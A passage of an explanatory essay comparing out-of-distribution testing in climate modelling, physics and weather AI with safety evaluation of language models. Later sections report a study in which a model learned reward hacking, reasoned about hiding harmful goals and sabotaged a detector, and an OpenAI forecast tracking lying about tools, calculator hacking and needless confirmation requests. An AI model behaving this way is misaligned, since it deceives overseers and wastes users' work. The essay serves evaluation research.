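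Simulated users that lack some of real users' behaviour can badly distort a test of an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of real users are sarcastic, evasive or upset, and that simulated users never are. If the agent fails 2% of the time with ordinary users and 20% with the others, it will fail 2% of the time in simulation but 7.4% of the time with real users. This is an extreme form of covariate shift, in which the mix of users differs but the agent's failure rate with each kind of user is the same. Reweighting can't correct it, because the simulated data contain no difficult users to weight more heavily.

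Wu and Khatua suggest using a small amount of real data to seed more targeted generation. That may help, but examples alone aren't always enough, as Kissane and colleagues found when they gave their auditor real user messages.

### Checking a generator of text

An overall realism score is a poor test for rare cases. Suppose a generator is perfect except that it never produces a case that makes up 1% of real conversations. The best possible domain classifier recognises that case and has to guess about everything else, so its AUC is

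$$0.01\times1+0.99\times0.5=0.505$$

Few developers would notice such a small difference from 0.5. It is better to list important rare cases from real use and count each one separately. If a case makes up 0.1% of real conversations, a faithful generator should produce about ten examples in 10,000 conversations, and the chance that it would produce none is less than one in 10,000. Generating 10,000 conversations is easy, but it is harder to collect enough real ones to know that the case exists and how common it is.

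Physicists use a domain classifier to find gaps that nobody has listed. If it was trained on equal numbers of real and generated examples, and $C(x)$ is its probability that $x$ is real, then Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend looking at

$$w(x)=\frac{C(x)}{1-C(x)}\approx\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

A large $w$ indicates a kind of example that the generator produces too rarely. Kinds it never produces appear only in the real conversations, so developers should also calculate $w$ for those conversations and read the ones with the highest values.

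Developers should use the same real conversations in these checks for every generator and keep them out of the training data and the prompts. Comparing each generator only with the previous one can hide a steady decline. If each generator produces 10% fewer difficult users than the last, each drop looks minor, but after ten steps only 35% are left. When users' habits change, developers can add a second reference set and keep the first for comparison.

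It also helps to generate data with models from different families, but disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. If the same agent fails at very different rates with two simulated users, at least one of the simulators is wrong. If the rates are similar, both simulators may still leave out the same people, as Wu and Khatua's probabilities suggest. A few hundred real users are a better check for this than a third language model.

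## Predicting conditions for which no real data exist

Researchers can compare a simulated user with real users, but nobody can observe the climate of 2098. Climate scientists can measure a simulation's errors in today's climate. To estimate its errors in a warmer climate, they have to assume that something stays the same, and their methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Bias correction

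The simplest assumption is that today's error will persist. If a simulation of the past is too warm on average, scientists subtract the difference from its projection:

$$\hat y_{\text{future}}=y^{\text{sim}}_{\text{future}}-\left(\bar y^{\text{sim}}_{\text{past}}-\bar y^{\text{obs}}_{\text{past}}\right)$$

In a hypothetical mountain valley, spring temperatures average 5 °C. A simulation gives 2 °C because it has too much snow, which reflects sunlight, so a correction adds 3 °C. By 2090 the snow is gone from both the valley and the simulation, and both are at 9 °C. The correction still adds 3 °C, which turns an accurate projection into one of 12 °C.

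Quantile mapping corrects the whole distribution instead of only the average. It replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank:

$$\hat y=F_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{sim}}(y)\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{sim}}(y)$ is the share of past simulated values below $y$, and $F_{\text{obs}}^{-1}$ gives the observed value with the same share of observations below it. A future day hotter than any in the past simulation falls outside the range this mapping covers, so scientists have to guess how the mapping continues. *Less is more* (Marey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says that quantile mapping fails in extreme events, when complicated spatial patterns matter most.

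Particle physicists make a similar assumption when they use a scale factor outside its control region. But they can check that assumption on other real collisions, as ATLAS did with top quarks.

### Inputs that change little with warming

Another approach is to describe the atmosphere in terms that mean the same in any climate. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) tests this on a common task. Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide, which is too wide to show individual storm clouds. The researchers trained networks to predict how much these small-scale processes heat and moisten each column. The training data came from a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet 4 °C cooler than today, and the test data from one 4 °C warmer than today.

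In the warm tropics, where surface temperatures were higher than any in training, the squared error was about ten times as large as in the cold climate. Humidity was the main cause. The maximum amount of water vapour that air can hold rises by about 7% per degree, so air 8 °C warmer can hold about 70% more, and the network received values far outside its training range. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour divided by this maximum, mostly stays between 0 and 1 in both climates. Giving the network relative humidity instead of the amount of vapour cut the error by a factor of five to ten.

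The researchers also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and adjusted the heat carried by evaporation for how dry the air near the surface is. With all three changes, the error in the warm tropics came within about 25% of that of a network trained in the warm climate. Over the whole planet, the mean squared errors, in (W/m²)², were:

| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Same climate | 8 °C warmer | Same temperature, with continents |
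|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Neural network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| The same, with standard measures against overfitting | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The ordinary neural network beat linear regression in the climate it was trained on and did almost three times worse in the warmer climate. Its extra flexibility helped only within the training range.

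Like adversarial adaptation, the transformations bring the input distributions closer together, but they come from known physics, so they need no examples from the target climate. Beucler and colleagues chose the transformations by how well they worked at today's temperatures and then tested them on the much warmer climate, so the final test did not influence the choice.

The transformations handle the change they were designed for and aren't reliable for others. Evaporation over land doesn't follow the formula that works over oceans. Networks trained on the warm ocean planet and tested on a warm planet with continents had an error of 1,241 with transformed inputs, barely better than the 1,354 with ordinary inputs and much worse than linear regression's 507. All these tests ran in simulators and checked single predictions, not decades of simulated climate in which errors could build up.

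### Emergent constraints

Climate models disagree about the future, but their disagreements sometimes follow a pattern that scientists can check today. An emergent constraint is a relationship, across many climate models, between something observable now, $X$, and an uncertain feature of the future climate, $Y$. Scientists fit a line to the models and read off the value of $Y$ that goes with the observed $X$:

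$$\hat Y=a+bX_{\text{obs}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)\approx b^2\sigma_X^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

where $\sigma_X$ is the uncertainty of the observation and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the scatter of the models around the line.

In the best-established example, snow retreats as the climate warms, and the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, causing further warming. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) reports that models differ almost threefold in the strength of this feedback. But the same process happens every spring, and satellites can measure it. In three generations of models, those with a strong springtime feedback have also had a strong one under climate change.

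The snow example is convincing because the same physical process drives $X$ and $Y$. Other constraints have a weaker basis. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) point out in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful* that scientists who search large archives of model output for long enough will find strong correlations by chance. With 30 independent models, two unrelated quantities correlate beyond ±0.36 about 5% of the time.

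Climate models aren't independent either, because modelling groups share code and ideas. If 30 models carry only as much information as ten independent ones, a correlation beyond ±0.36 occurs by chance about 30% of the time. Shared code also makes a new generation of models a weaker test of an old constraint than it seems. Even so, Williamson and colleagues report that constraints found in one generation of models on the warming from doubled carbon dioxide predicted less well in the next.

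Using the fitted line also assumes that the real climate behaves like one more model from the same collection. If every model lacks some process, such as a sudden collapse of an ice sheet, the real climate may lie far from the line. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) sets out these strong assumptions and shows how to weaken them, partly because the usual error bars may be too narrow.

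### Perfect-model tests

In a perfect-model test, scientists treat one climate model's output as the truth. They give a prediction method only the model's simulated past, then compare its predictions with the model's simulated future. Nowack and Watson-Parris recommend such tests for relationships learned from historical data, because each model's simulated future is known. The tests are a version of the held-out simulator test and have the same weakness, since all the models may share an error.

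In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four networks this way. The networks stand in for slower climate models and predict monthly temperature and rainfall from emissions. In the standard test, they train on the period 1850–2014 and three future scenarios, then predict a fourth, middle scenario called SSP2-4.5. The last number in a scenario's name is roughly its greenhouse forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre.

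The researchers changed the train-test split in two ways. In the time test, they trained on 1850–2014 and tested on 2015–2023. In the scenario tests, they held out each of the other three scenarios in turn. The table shows how much the temperature error changed from the standard test, as a range over five climate models.

| Test data | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX | ClimaX, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
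| 2015–2023 | −25% to −9% | −4% to +2% | −8% to −1% | −22% to −13% |
| SSP1-2.6 | +45% to +67% | −4% to +2% | +30% to +135% | +56% to +104% |
| SSP3-7.0 | −25% to −11% | −1% to +1% | −1% to +15% | −6% to −1% |
| SSP5-8.5 | +28% to +69% | −4% to +2% | −1% to +37% | +3% to +26% |

The large increases are for the lowest and highest scenarios. SSP3-7.0 lies between other scenarios in the training data, so predicting it is closer to interpolation. The years 2015–2023 closely resemble the decades before them and may be easier to predict, so the lower errors for that period don't show that the networks predict a changing climate well.

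Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, criticise comparisons of this kind because some conditions are harder to predict for any model. They propose dividing the error by that of the same kind of model trained on the test conditions:

$$e_r(i,j)=\frac{L(f_i,X_j)}{L(f_j,X_j)}$$

Here $L(f_i,X_j)$ is the error of a model trained on conditions $i$ and tested on conditions $j$. In the study by Beucler and colleagues, a network trained in the warm climate had an error of about 362, so the ratio is about 6 with ordinary inputs and 1.2 with transformed ones. Navarro and colleagues don't report such ratios. But ConvLSTM's errors hardly changed on the same test data, so harder scenarios are unlikely to explain all of the other networks' losses.

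Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also looked for a test that uses real data. They used the change from winter to summer as a stand-in for climate change, an idea taken from emergent constraints. In each of four regions, they tried up to 200 network designs. They trained one copy of each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer season, and trained another copy on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three regions, the designs that coped better with the change of season also coped better with the later period. In the fourth, the climate had changed too little to separate good designs from bad ones.

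They then trained 336 networks on single seasons of a detailed simulation and found that the error ratio generally rose with the distance between seasons. A simple physical model with 38 adjustable parameters was much more robust than the networks but less accurate in the season it was fitted to. Splitting a network into separate parts for clear and cloudy skies gave a result between the two. The seasonal test is easy to run and uses real weather, but the change across 2019–2025 is mild compared with the change expected by the end of the century.

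### Error and distance from the training climate

If error grows with distance from the training data, researchers may be able to forecast it before they have real data to check against. Marey and colleagues measured this relationship for downscaling, which turns a coarse weather map into a detailed one. Their network produced 1-kilometre maps of the area around Montreal and Ottawa from 32-kilometre data. They trained it on different combinations of one to eight months and tested it on the months left out.

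The distance $d$ is the gap between the average temperature and humidity of the test month and those of the training months, with each measured in standard deviations of the training data. The typical temperature error, in °C, followed

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=0.83+2.95\,d$$

Distance explained 90% of the variance in the error, and the number of training months explained 7%. When a network was trained on one July, adding a second July to its training data left its error on January at about 27 °C. Adding two Mays to the two Julys reduced the error to 14.3 °C. Beyond a distance of about 0.8, smoothing the coarse map worked better than the network.

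The formula explains 90% of the variance but can still be imprecise for individual cases. For a network trained on one July and tested on January, $d$ was 11.0, and the formula predicts an error of 33 °C, compared with an actual error of 29.1 °C. For a test month very close to the training data, it predicts 1.2 °C, compared with an actual 2.8 °C. The formula was fitted to 112 pairs of network and test month, but these included only eight different months, so the researchers refitted it eight times, leaving out one month each time. It still explained 89% of the variance. However, the 90% prediction intervals contained only 78% of the errors for Januaries, the cases furthest from the training data.

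Distance from the training data also has to be measured in the right variables to predict errors. Distance in temperature and humidity was almost unrelated to errors in predicted humidity, and errors in wind depended on a separate measure of air circulation. In new regions, distance did not predict the errors, and the unfamiliar terrain mattered more. Vancouver was much closer to the training data than Calgary (0.33 against 1.75), yet the errors at weather stations during a heatwave were almost the same, at 5.30 and 5.35 °C.

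The researchers tested only past months. For a future climate, even $d$ would have to come from a climate model.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model's average accuracy over all weather can hide a complete failure on the rarest events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was present anywhere, which was a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained these three versions and two others five times each, producing 25 models.

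The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and in this dataset Category 5 begins at about 970 hectopascals. The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, though both underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms rarely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals, and it predicted that storms already strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. It was about as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather and even on the storms' tracks, so the usual scores did not reveal this failure.

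Of the two further versions, one was trained without strong storms from the North Atlantic only, and the other without those from the western Pacific only. Each did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean than the version trained on none from anywhere. Storms outside the tropics often have equally low pressure, but they work differently, and having them in the training data didn't help.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found a similar pattern in Dubai's flood of April 2024. Rainfall averaged about 60 millimetres across the area in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 there in the training data. Two of three AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers attribute these forecasts mainly to similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions in the training data, and found no evidence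 that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

Forecast models based on physical equations predict new extremes better than AI models do. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with the main European physics-based model on local records for heat, cold and wind. The AI models were mostly better on average weather but worse on records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They also tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they had trained on the same data.

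Newer AI models have improved some storm forecasts. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a model called FGN predicted storm positions better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also trained on a historical database of cyclones. Its forecasts of track, strength and size were as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Both models had strong storms in their training data, so neither result shows that AI models can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

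### Safety training that did not reach agentic tasks

Records of how people use language models have a similar gap. They contain millions of ordinary requests, few situations in which a model could do serious harm, and nothing about models more capable than those already released. Developers can invent high-stakes situations, but the shutdown audits by Kissane and colleagues show how hard it is to make them realistic.

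The Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) shows how ordinary tests can miss a serious problem. The researchers started with a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text. Using either synthetic documents or a prompt, they told it about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program early with the code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because such tricks worked in them.

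The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, which the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful goals. It also cooperated with fictional malicious actors. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on the study's own code, helping to build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Its detectors were on average 65% as effective as those from a baseline model.

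The researchers next applied standard safety training, in which a model learns to give the responses people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. Someone who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

Three changes helped: preventing the model from learning to cheat, using more varied prompts in safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Their explanation is that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that permission to cheat weakens this association. Similarly,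 in the cheese experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues, models learned different lessons from the same behaviour depending on the explanation.

The percentages don't estimate how often a released model would misbehave, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose environments where those tricks worked. The comparison between chats and agentic tasks is more informative because it concerns the same model. It amounts to a perfect-model test of chat-based evaluation, since the researchers already knew how the model behaved in agentic tasks, and the chat results predicted that behavior badly. Kutasov and colleagues describe much the same gap in Claude 4's training, where nobody had created it on purpose.

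Developers could also copy the cyclone experiment by removing every severe situation from a model's safety training, keeping the mild ones, and testing the model on severe ones. For a second model, they could remove severe situations in only one field, such as finance. If only the second model behaved well in severe financial cases, the developers would know that they need severe examples, but not from every field. The "difficult advice" training in *Teaching Claude Why* carried over to quite different tests, but it doesn't show whether mild examples alone would be enough, because its dilemmas, such as the one about the power grid, already involved high stakes.

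The closest equivalent of relative humidity would be a principle that applies however much is at stake, such as checking whether the people responsible have authorised an action. Anthropic's constitutional documents are partly an attempt to teach such principles. Beucler and colleagues knew from physics how the limit on humidity changes with temperature, but no comparable law guarantees that a model which respects a principle in small matters will also respect it when much more is at stake.

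### Test scores as an emergent constraint

A developer with several released models could plot each model's score on a safety test against its rate of misbehaviour in real use, fit a line, and use that line to predict the next model's rate from its test score. Researchers have already fitted a baseline forecast on earlier GPT-5 models.

This resembles an emergent constraint, with the past models in place of the climate models. Climate scientists have only simulated values of $Y$, whereas the developer has observed $Y$ for each past model in real use. But if no released model has ever been caught in severe misbehaviour, such as sabotaging its users' work, every point on the plot has $Y=0$ and there is no slope to fit. The developer would then have to use behaviour in an extreme synthetic test as $Y$, and would depend on the simulation as much as a climate scientist does.

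The small number of models is also a serious problem. With six independent models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. If the six are three pairs of near-copies, there are only three independent points, and the correlation has to exceed 0.997. Successive models from one company share training data, methods and often the same starting network, so six of them may well provide closer to three independent points than six.

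Predicting the next model also means going beyond the range of the data if scores keep rising. For $n$ past models with scores $x_i$ and scatter $s$ around the line, the standard error of a prediction at a new score $x$ is

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

With six evenly spaced scores and a new model one step beyond them, the 95% interval is about ±3.8$s$. With 30 models and a new score in the middle of their range, it would be ±2.1$s$. Both figures assume that the models are independent and that the linear trend holds for the new model.

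The trend across earlier language models may not continue if developers train newer ones on scenarios like those in the test. Similarly, Nowack and Watson-Parris warn that a climate model's match to past temperatures is weaker evidence about the future when modellers have tuned the model to produce that match. A more capable language model could also gain an ability that none of the earlier ones had, much as the climate could pass a tipping point that is absent from the record.

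A relationship between the test and real use would be more trustworthy if both involved the same behaviour, as with snow in spring and snow under climate change. Whether a coding agent alters tests in an audit plausibly predicts whether it alters them for customers, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting whether the agent would resist being shut down. Models from other companies would add more independent data points than further versions of the same model.

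## Choosing and checking a correction when the right answers are unknown

A developer who forecasts a new model's behaviour can compare the forecast with real use after release, but physicists may never learn the right answers for their real data. They therefore can't directly measure whether a correction has improved a network's estimates. Instead, they test the correction method on data with known answers and guard against steering the analysis towards the result they expect.

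### Closure tests

A closure test runs a whole analysis on artificial data made from a known answer, to see whether it recovers that answer. Barontini, Costantini and colleagues (2025) tested NNPDF, a neural-network method that infers from many past experiments how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, in this way in *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data*. They picked one possible answer as the truth, calculated what the experiments should then have measured, and added random errors of the size that the experiments report. They made 25 such datasets, each with different random errors, and ran the full method on each. The method's 68% intervals contained the truth 72% of the time, so its error bars were slightly too wide.

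*The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021), which describes the same method, notes that such a test assumes the experiments' own uncertainties are correct. Barontini and colleagues dropped that assumption by understating the correlated errors, which shift many measurements together, for a third of the data.

| Correlated errors given to the method, as a share of the true ones | 68% intervals that contained the truth |
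|---|---|
| 100% | 72% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 0% | 52% |

The method coped with moderate understatement of the correlated errors because its error bars barely shrank. When the stated correlated errors were zero, the error bars did shrink, and predictions for a related set of measurements that the researchers had left out of the fit were typically wrong by 2.7 times their stated uncertainty. An ordinary closure test would not have revealed this, because it uses the correct errors throughout.

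### Coverage

The share of intervals that contain the truth is their coverage. For $n$ simulated examples with true values $\theta_i^*$ and intervals $I(x_i)$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\theta_i^*\in I(x_i)\big]$$

Suppose a network's 68% intervals contain the truth in only 450 of 1,000 examples. Correct intervals would contain it in about 680, give or take 15, so chance can't explain the shortfall. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their true standard deviation is 1.67 times the stated one. A result that appears to be 3 standard deviations from a theory's prediction is then only 1.8 away. Chance alone produces a gap that large 7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a gap of 3 standard deviations.

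One remedy is to relabel the intervals. In this example, the network's 90% intervals contain the truth about 68% of the time, so physicists could report those as the 68% intervals. But the 45% coverage of the original 68% intervals could also come from a network whose error bars are the right size and whose estimates are all about 1.1 standard deviations too high. In that case, physicists should shift the estimates and leave the error bars alone. They can tell the two faults apart by plotting the errors.

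*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured coverage for the main methods of simulation-based inference on seven problems, from queues to gravitational waves. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Averaging the results of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage but did not always eliminate the overconfidence. The researchers argue that intervals that are too wide are better than intervals that are too narrow, because wrongly excluding the true value can misdirect research.

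A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would have perfect coverage, so good coverage doesn't make a network useful. Hermans and colleagues also assume that the simulator is correct. When a network is tested on data from a different simulator, its coverage can fall sharply, as it did for the Astrid network described earlier.

### Injected signals

Physicists can also add a fake signal to real data and see whether the analysis finds it. At LIGO, an observatory for gravitational waves, an actuator moves the detector's mirrors as a passing wave would. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) calls this an end-to-end test because the fake signal passes through the real instrument as well as the software.

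Sometimes a small team injects a fake signal without telling the other researchers. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports one that was injected while the ground near one detector was shaking more than usual. A data-quality rule rejected that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of events. A test on clean simulated data would not have revealed the problem.

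Physicists searching for dark matter use fake events, known as salt, to avoid tuning an analysis towards the events they hope to see. In *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), a computer replaced 393 recorded events with salt without revealing how many. After the physicists had made their selections, 105 salt events and 401 real ones remained in the signal region.

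*Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) identifies making fake events, known as salt, believable as the main difficulty. Uson (2026) describes how LZ, a large dark-matter detector, builds them from real calibration pulses that the analysts haven't seen. Salt can also hide problems. The LUX experiment found two groups of faulty events only after removing its salt, and *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016) describes the extra selection rules the experiment then had to add.

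### Blinding

Physicists who get an unexpected result look for a bug, usually find one, and keep fixing bugs until the result looks right. According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, the mistake is to stop there, because bugs that push the result towards the expected value remain. Blinding is meant to prevent this by hiding the result until the analysis is final. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025), software shifted each cosmological parameter by a secret random amount, up to five standard deviations, before anyone saw it. The physicists could still see how well the model fitted the data.

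They also decide in advance which tests the analysis must pass. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports that the next analysis passed all its tests only after the collaboration made a change while still blind.

Blinding can make real faults harder to find. *Status of the $S_8$ Tension* (2026) cites the KiDS-Legacy lensing survey, whose blinding hampered the diagnosis of subtle errors. Blinding also can't guarantee that an analysis is free of bugs. In *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026), researchers found a bug after seeing the result and had to rerun the analysis. They disclosed this, and also that the main authors had accidentally seen the result early, so readers can judge how much protection the blinding gave.

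### The uncertainty budget and a way to fool it

Physicists also list every known way the simulation could be wrong. For each one, they change the simulation, keep the network the same, and record how much the result changes. If three independent sources of error contribute 3%, 2% and 1%, the total uncertainty is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2+1^2}\approx3.7\%$. If the first two have the same cause, they add directly to 5%, and the total is about 5.1%.

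Some entries in this budget are little more than conventions. Nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles a detector records, so physicists often run two programs with different approximate models, Pythia and Herwig, and treat the difference between their results as one standard deviation.

Ghosh and Nachman (2021) show in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* how training can make this difference misleading. They trained a network on Pythia jets to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets. At a threshold that kept 10% of the W jets, its ability to reject ordinary jets differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. They then used adversarial training to make another network's output look the same for both programs, and the difference fell to about 20%.

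A third program, Sherpa, stood in for the real world. The gap between Pythia and Sherpa was almost the same for both networks. A physicist who had only Pythia and Herwig, as is common, would have reported half the uncertainty with no real improvement. The adversarial network was also worse at separating the jets.

Ghosh and Nachman found the same problem with an approximate calculation. Physicists usually estimate its uncertainty by doubling and halving an arbitrary scale in the formula. Adversarial training cut the network's sensitivity to this scale by at least half, but the difference from a more precise calculation stayed the same or grew.

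The difference between Pythia and Herwig was useful because it may have been about as large as the difference between either program and reality. Training reduced the difference between the programs without fixing their flaws. In general, a measure stops working as a check once it becomes a training target. In Kharuk's air-shower study, for example, agreement between networks with different random seeds was a good guide to accuracy, but it would stop being one if the networks were trained to agree.

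Using a check to choose between models also weakens the check, though less, as with the held-out simulators described earlier. If 20 networks all have a true error of 10%, and a test measures each with a random error of 1 percentage point, the lowest measured error will average about 8.1%.

Ghosh and Nachman advise against training a model to be insensitive to a theory uncertainty until physicists can break that uncertainty down into a complete set of well-defined sources. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) attempts this breakdown for approximate calculations by giving each independent source its own unknown parameter. For the models behind Pythia and Herwig, a third simulation program remains useful as a check only if physicists keep it out of the training.

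### Models with planted faults

The closest thing in alignment to an injected signal is a model with a planted fault. Researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, such as approving insecure code whenever the user mentions a deadline. They then give it to auditors, human or automated, who don't know what the fault is. Because the researchers know the fault, they can measure how often the auditors find it. The model in the reward-hacking study by MacDiarmid and colleagues was close to a planted-fault model, since the researchers had supplied the cheating tricks.

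A good test would include some models without a planted fault, just as the data LIGO's searchers examine usually contain no injection. If auditors know that every model has a fault, they will keep looking until they find something, and the test won't show how often they raise false alarms.

The results also need error bars. If auditors find nine of ten planted faults, their true success rate could be anywhere from 55% to almost 100%, even for faults of the same kind. Natural faults may be harder to find, because faults that are deliberately trained in may be unusually consistent or leave other traces. If developers improve an auditing tool until it finds a set of planted faults, they need new faults to test it.

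### How deployment simulation works

Planted faults measure what auditors can find, not how often a new model will misbehave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts those rates:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each one.
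2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour with an automated auditor.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader model, and use it to count each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI's study, published in June 2026, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and the rest were mostly signs of misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results.

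OpenAI's researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered their final forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day, so both sets of forecasts were blind. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

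The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Across the three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they never drew an unsafe reply and so could not show a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

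The forecast rates were mostly close too. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. A few of the categories for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
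| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 21 times too low and predicted a fall, but the rate tripled.

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The main test scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the real count. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p=0.66$). This result depends heavily on a few common categories, and the simulation would have had the better average if the fabricated-facts category had been left out.

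The simulation was more accurate than the unchanged-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so the 8 of 11 figure overstates how useful the forecasts would be before a release.

Blinding did not prevent errors here either. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured the simulation. They also corrected a mistake in the estimates from the challenging prompts. After both corrections, the simulation outperformed those prompts in six of nine categories instead of eight, and the $p$-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers published both versions and say that the final comparison is no longer confirmatory.

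The automated auditor would have found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knows of in these conversations, before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kind and conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the auditor finds every new kind that appears at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. The researchers did not test this assumption, and one success is weak evidence for it. They could test it by adding known misbehaviour to the sample at low rates and measuring how much of it the auditor finds.

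### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people use the new model for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on openings from its own conversations. Write $r(A\to B)$ for the simulated rate when model $A$ continues conversations from model $B$, and $r(A)$ for $A$'s real rate. Then

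$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first factor on the right measures the shift in conversation openings (prefixes), and the second measures the fidelity of the simulated environment. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. Without the environment's errors, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from what serves real users, and they have since fixed this.

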